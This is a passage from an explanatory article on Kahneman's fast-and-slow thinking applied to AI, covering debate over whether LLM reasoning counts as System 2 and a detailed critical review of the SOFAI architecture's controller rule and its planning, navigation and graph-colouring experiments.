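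Other tests confirm that the weakness is real but uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 visual abilities, eight models all failed 461 of 2,876 items on each of three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 abilities but trailed another model in colour perception. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, scored higher than people on questions about spatial relations such as "closer to" in real scenes, with 94.2% correct against 87.2%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the gap is only indicative. On simulated scenes, people did better than all the base models.

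### Is written reasoning a System 2?

Some researchers deny that it is. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, argue that a language model's written steps are "more of the same generation, not a System 2 that audits it". The process that produces a mistake also produces the line that is supposed to catch it. Nor do they think that Lean fills the gap, because a proof checker examines the finished proof and has nothing to say about which paths were worth trying. That judgement stays in the network's parameters, where nobody can read it. (Two of the four authors work for a company that sells a memory design the paper promotes as part of the remedy.)

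The objection sets a standard that people can't meet, by Chuma and colleagues' own account. They agree with the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reasoning is itself a form of intuition, applied to reasons, and that no separate system supervises it. If so, a person's second thoughts are also intuition. Chuma and colleagues could answer that other people criticise a human reasoner's arguments, whereas a model's go unchecked. This is a better objection, though it concerns the people around a reasoner rather than the reasoning itself, and it applies less to a model whose training rewarded correct answers.

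Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improves answers on text. This also counts against the objection, since adding steps should make no difference if they are only decorative. Still, a step can improve an answer without accurately showing how the model reached it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* goes to the other extreme and calls large language models in general "quintessential System 2 machines", partly because they generate text one piece at a time. The label is useful in practice because the guide is about building fast classifiers, which can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes half a second to five seconds. But it is too generous as psychology, since people also produce speech one word at a time, and Kahneman assigned most of that to System 1. Sequential output counts as System 2 only if the intermediate steps help produce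 the answer, as the carried 1 does in the addition.

A further objection is that today's models learn "essentially nothing" once in use, as Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. A person who works through enough multiplications begins to know some of the answers at sight, but a model that spends an hour on a problem has to start again the next day unless someone saves its notes. Developers can train the next model on the solutions, which resembles the step from Mode-2 to Mode-1, but Dupoux and colleagues would reply that the engineers are then running the learning process, not the machine. LeCun now puts more weight on learning than on the two modes. He and his coauthors propose a System A that learns by observing, a System B that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. They say this division is independent of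 Kahneman's, despite the similar names.

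## Rossi's systems that choose between fast and slow solvers

Francesca Rossi, who moderated the fireside conversation, later built systems that try a quick method first and call a slower one only when it seems worthwhile. She and Andrea Loreggia had already published a short conference paper in 2019 with "thinking fast and slow in AI" in its title. In October 2020 she and ten colleagues at IBM and four universities proposed a research programme based on Kahneman's book.

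Booch and colleagues took from Kahneman the idea that fast thinking builds a rough and sometimes biased model of what causes what, which people use to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone who sees a glass about to fall, for example, reaches for it without working anything out. They also adopted his account of practice, in which the solutions that slow thinking finds become examples that fast thinking can use. In their view, machines were missing part of System 1 as well as System 2. Machine learning at the time lacked this basic grasp of causes, so they compared it to System 1 only "very loosely".

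In the paper, Booch and colleagues mostly asked questions. They asked whether a machine should have two kinds of thinking or more, and whether it should copy the human limit of one hard task at a time or run many slow processes in parallel. They also asked how to score a combined system, since researchers usually judge learning programs by accuracy and logical ones by correctness. Rossi's group did most of its later work on when a machine should switch from fast to slow thinking. Booch and colleagues suggested switching when the fast method finds no answer, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when somebody will want an explanation.

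### How SOFAI works

A year later, *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI: the Role of Metacognition* (2021) described an architecture called SOFAI, for "Slow and Fast AI". Its fast solvers rely on past experience and its slow solvers reason or search. A separate controller handles metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. The system works as follows:

1. A problem arrives, and a fast solver proposes an answer along with its confidence in it.
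2. The controller makes a quick check. It accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake, or if there is too little time or memory to do anything else.
3. Otherwise it uses records of past problems to estimate how much better a slow solver's answer would be and what it would cost.
4. It calls the slow solver only if the expected extra reward is greater than the expected cost.
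5. The system records the outcome, which gives it more experience for the next problem.

The controller multiplies the expected reward of the fast answer by the fast solver's confidence. If R₁ and R₂ are the expected rewards of the fast and slow answers, c is the confidence and K is the cost of the slow solver, the controller calls the slow solver when

R₂ − c × R₁ > K

The paper describes multiplying reward by confidence as risk-averse, which is true only if rewards are positive. If a move is likely to lose 50 points, a confidence of 0.5 turns −50 into −25 and makes the doubtful move look better.

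*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed rule for planning problems, where a program must find a series of actions that achieves a set of goals. This example uses the paper's default settings, but the other numbers are invented. A system with plenty of past experience has 60 seconds to achieve ten goals. The fast solver proposes a plan with a confidence of 0.5. Its earlier plans achieved 90% of their goals on average, so the controller lowers the confidence to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so the controller runs further checks.

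It finds that the plan would achieve seven of the ten goals, and the same discount lowers the plan's score to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The slow solver usually takes 20 seconds on problems this hard, which is 20/50 = 0.4 of the 50 seconds remaining. The controller assumes that the slow solver's plan would be perfect, so it starts from a score of 1 and subtracts that fraction multiplied by 0.4 (one minus the risk-aversion setting of 0.6). The slow solver scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is more than 0.63, so the controller calls it. If only 21 seconds remained, the slow solver would score about 0.62 and the controller would keep the fast plan.

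### Finding a way across a grid

*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) tested SOFAI on ten random 9 × 9 grids. An agent had to travel from a start to a goal. It lost 4 points for every move and 50 for every broken rule, such as entering a forbidden cell, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten failed and could take the agent to a random neighbouring cell.

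The fast solver chose the move with the best record in that cell. The slow solver used a psychological model of human choice, in which attention shifts between considerations (here, reaching the goal and obeying the rules) until one option has enough support. The researchers compared SOFAI with each solver alone and with two agents that learned by trial and error, one of which ignored the rules. Every agent made 1,000 journeys.

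SOFAI earned more reward than either of its solvers alone and took less time. At first it mostly used the slow solver, but after about 450 journeys it used the fast one more often. The slow solver's journeys had given the fast one good examples to learn from. The fast solver never got these examples when it worked alone, and it did badly throughout.

Ganapini and colleagues also reported that SOFAI's routes were more human-like than the fast solver's. But they measured this by comparing the routes with those of the slow solver, which is part of SOFAI, and not with those of people. They also set the required gain to zero in the reported results, so once the controller flagged a fast move as doubtful, it would call the slow solver for any expected improvement if there was time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a fast solver can learn from a slow one than that the controller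 is good at weighing expected gains against the resources needed.

In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues tested a later version that did weigh the slow solver's expected gain against the time it would take. They also added a reflection step. The controller replays recent journeys with only the slow solver and, if the results are better, calls it more often in future. With a fast solver that always chose the best-looking move, SOFAI's average reward was −156, compared with −208 for the slow solver alone and −622 for the fast solver alone. SOFAI took 100 milliseconds per journey, while the slow solver took 236 and the fast one 26. When the researchers raised the risk-aversion setting from its minimum to its maximum, SOFAI's use of the slow solver rose from 22% to 34% of moves, and the number of rules it broke per journey fell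 from 1.75 to 0.94.

They concluded that SOFAI matched or beat the slow solver on quality as well as speed. The paper's additional tests, which covered 60 combinations of controller settings, number of forbidden moves and randomness of the fast solver, support only the claim about speed. Used alone, the slow solver earned a higher average reward than SOFAI in 59 of the combinations, while SOFAI was faster in 56.

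### Making plans

Fabiano and colleagues used two sets of planning problems. In 700 of them, a robot arm had to stack between 4 and 13 blocks in a given arrangement, with a limit of 60 seconds. The other 240 were about what agents know, and had a limit of 90 seconds. A locked box contained a coin, one agent had the key, and the plan had to let certain agents find out which way up the coin was, often without others finding out.

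The slow solvers were two existing planners, Fast Downward for the blocks and EFP 2.0 for the coin. Each also served as the baseline. One kind of fast solver looked up the most similar problem in memory and reused its plan. Another, used only for the blocks, was Plansformer, a language model trained on planning problems and their solutions.

The best version of SOFAI solved 671 of the block problems, compared with 586 for Fast Downward, but took an average of 18.5 seconds rather than 12.3. On the coin problems, it solved 222 against 149 and cut the average time from 42.7 seconds to 14.5. However, a problem counted as solved if the plan achieved at least half of its goals, and the baseline planners did not return partial plans. The average share of goals achieved, a fairer measure, rose from 0.84 to 0.90 on the block problems and from 0.62 to 0.81 on the coin problems. A control version that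 picked an old plan at random still solved 181 coin problems, so almost half of the improvement in the number solved did not depend on finding a similar problem.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025), an overview in the magazine Communications of the ACM, reports a stricter test that accepted only complete plans. The test covered six kinds of planning problem, with 100 examples of each, and added a second slow planner, LPG.

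| System | Average time (seconds) | Correct plans | Optimal (shortest) plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Fast Downward alone | 17.07 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LPG alone | 0.66 | 100% | 45.5% |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 8.72 | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.2% |

SOFAI clearly improved on Fast Downward, which often ran out of time on the harder problems. LPG already solved every problem on its own, and did so faster than Plansformer, the language model that served as the fast solver. SOFAI produced shorter plans than LPG alone, because Plansformer's correct plans were nearly always optimal and LPG's often were not. The controller checked each of Plansformer's plans, accepted it if it achieved every goal, and otherwise called the slow planner if there was time. It never reached the step of comparing rewards and costs.

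### Language models that get another try

*A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) added retries for when the fast solver, a language model, fails. The controller sends the model the errors in its answer and lets it try again, and calls a slow solver only if the retries fail. Graph colouring means colouring a set of points with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. A program can easily check an answer by looking at each link, but correcting one can be hard because changing one point's colour may cause a clash elsewhere.

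In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues kept the retries and used a reasoning model as the slow solver. Neither solver is symbolic in this version, called SOFAI-LM, though the checker is an ordinary program. On solvable graphs with 25 points, SOFAI-LM solved 42% and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. On programs with a deliberately inserted bug, SOFAI-LM repaired 70% of those in Python and 73% of those in C++, while the reasoning model alone repaired 37% and 40%. SOFAI-LM was also faster on average in each case.

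The comparison favours SOFAI-LM because its fast model had up to 15 tries, with a check and specific feedback after each one. For a faulty program, the feedback could include an input that still failed and the correct output. The reasoning model, run on its own, got no such help. The researchers would have had to give it the same feedback and retries to find out whether the fast model or the feedback made the difference. Both models also had only about 8 billion parameters each, so the 2% is weak evidence about the much stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

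Khandelwal and colleagues also found that when the fast model gave up, passing its failed attempts to the reasoning model helped with debugging but hurt performance on graph colouring. They suggest that a failed repair is a good starting point when only one part of the program is wrong, whereas a bad colouring may need a fresh start.

### Does SOFAI need Kahneman's theory?

SOFAI's designers did not intend to copy the brain. Booch and colleagues had called the two systems metaphors for broad classes of processing, but SOFAI turns them into separate programs that each try to solve the whole problem, whereas people mix the two within a single task, such as long multiplication. SOFAI's separate controller also differs from Kahneman's account, in which slow thinking does the checking itself, often lazily. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* defends the separate controller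 with brain-imaging research that distinguishes metacognition from memory and reasoning. It also argues that the design lets engineers add or remove solvers without having to update the other solvers. This practical reason is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the brain works.

SOFAI's fast solvers also have much less to work with than System 1. They rely on a record of past rewards or a library of old plans, not a causal model of the world. Booch and colleagues had hoped for machines with common sense and causal reasoning, but the experiments did not test for either. Kahneman encouraged the project, and Ganapini and colleagues thanked him for his "continuous support" and "many enlightening discussions". They did not report what he thought of the design, and he had warned in December 2020 that people were taking the two-systems idea too far.

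Simple arithmetic explains much of the time saved. Suppose the fast solver takes time t₁ on every problem and solves a share p of them, and the slow solver would have taken t₂ on average on those same problems. Trying the fast solver first saves time if

t₁ < p × t₂

In *Dual Process Motion Planning*, Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026) applied a SOFAI-style design to steering a simulated robot around obstacles. Trying a neural network first cut the average time from 5.7 to 5.0 seconds with one slow solver, but raised it from 0.66 to 0.98 seconds with a quicker one. Success rates rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.1% with the first solver and from 82.0% to 84.1% with the second, but the routes were of lower quality. They concluded that the gap in running time between the fast and slow solvers mattered most.

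The controller also needs a way to detect when the fast answer is likely to be wrong. In most of the planning and language-model experiments, a program could check the answer. Many real problems have no such checker, so the system must rely on the fast solver's confidence. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested this with small decision models that answered questions about situations in the video game Doom. Five of them chose the right command 54% to 60% of the time, but differed greatly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring from 0.60 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The higher a model's score, the more it gained from passing its least confident 30% of answers to a reasoning model instead of a random 30%. A designer who chose the fast solver by accuracy alone could easily pick one whose confidence was a poor guide to which answers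 were wrong.

Bailo connects this switching with rational metareasoning, an older AI principle that a program should compute only when the result is worth the time and resources. SOFAI's decision rule follows from that principle without any psychology. Kahneman's theory may have helped more with the idea of turning slow skills into fast ones through practice. Yan and colleagues retrained their neural network on the slow solvers' solutions. Its success rate on new problems rose from 36% to 50% when it was trained on one solver's solutions, but only from 26% to 30% with the other's. The second solver planned long routes, which the network could not reliably reproduce because its input covered only its immediate surroundings. Kahneman's account of practice gives engineers a reason to try this kind of training, but it does not predict which skills a given network can learn.
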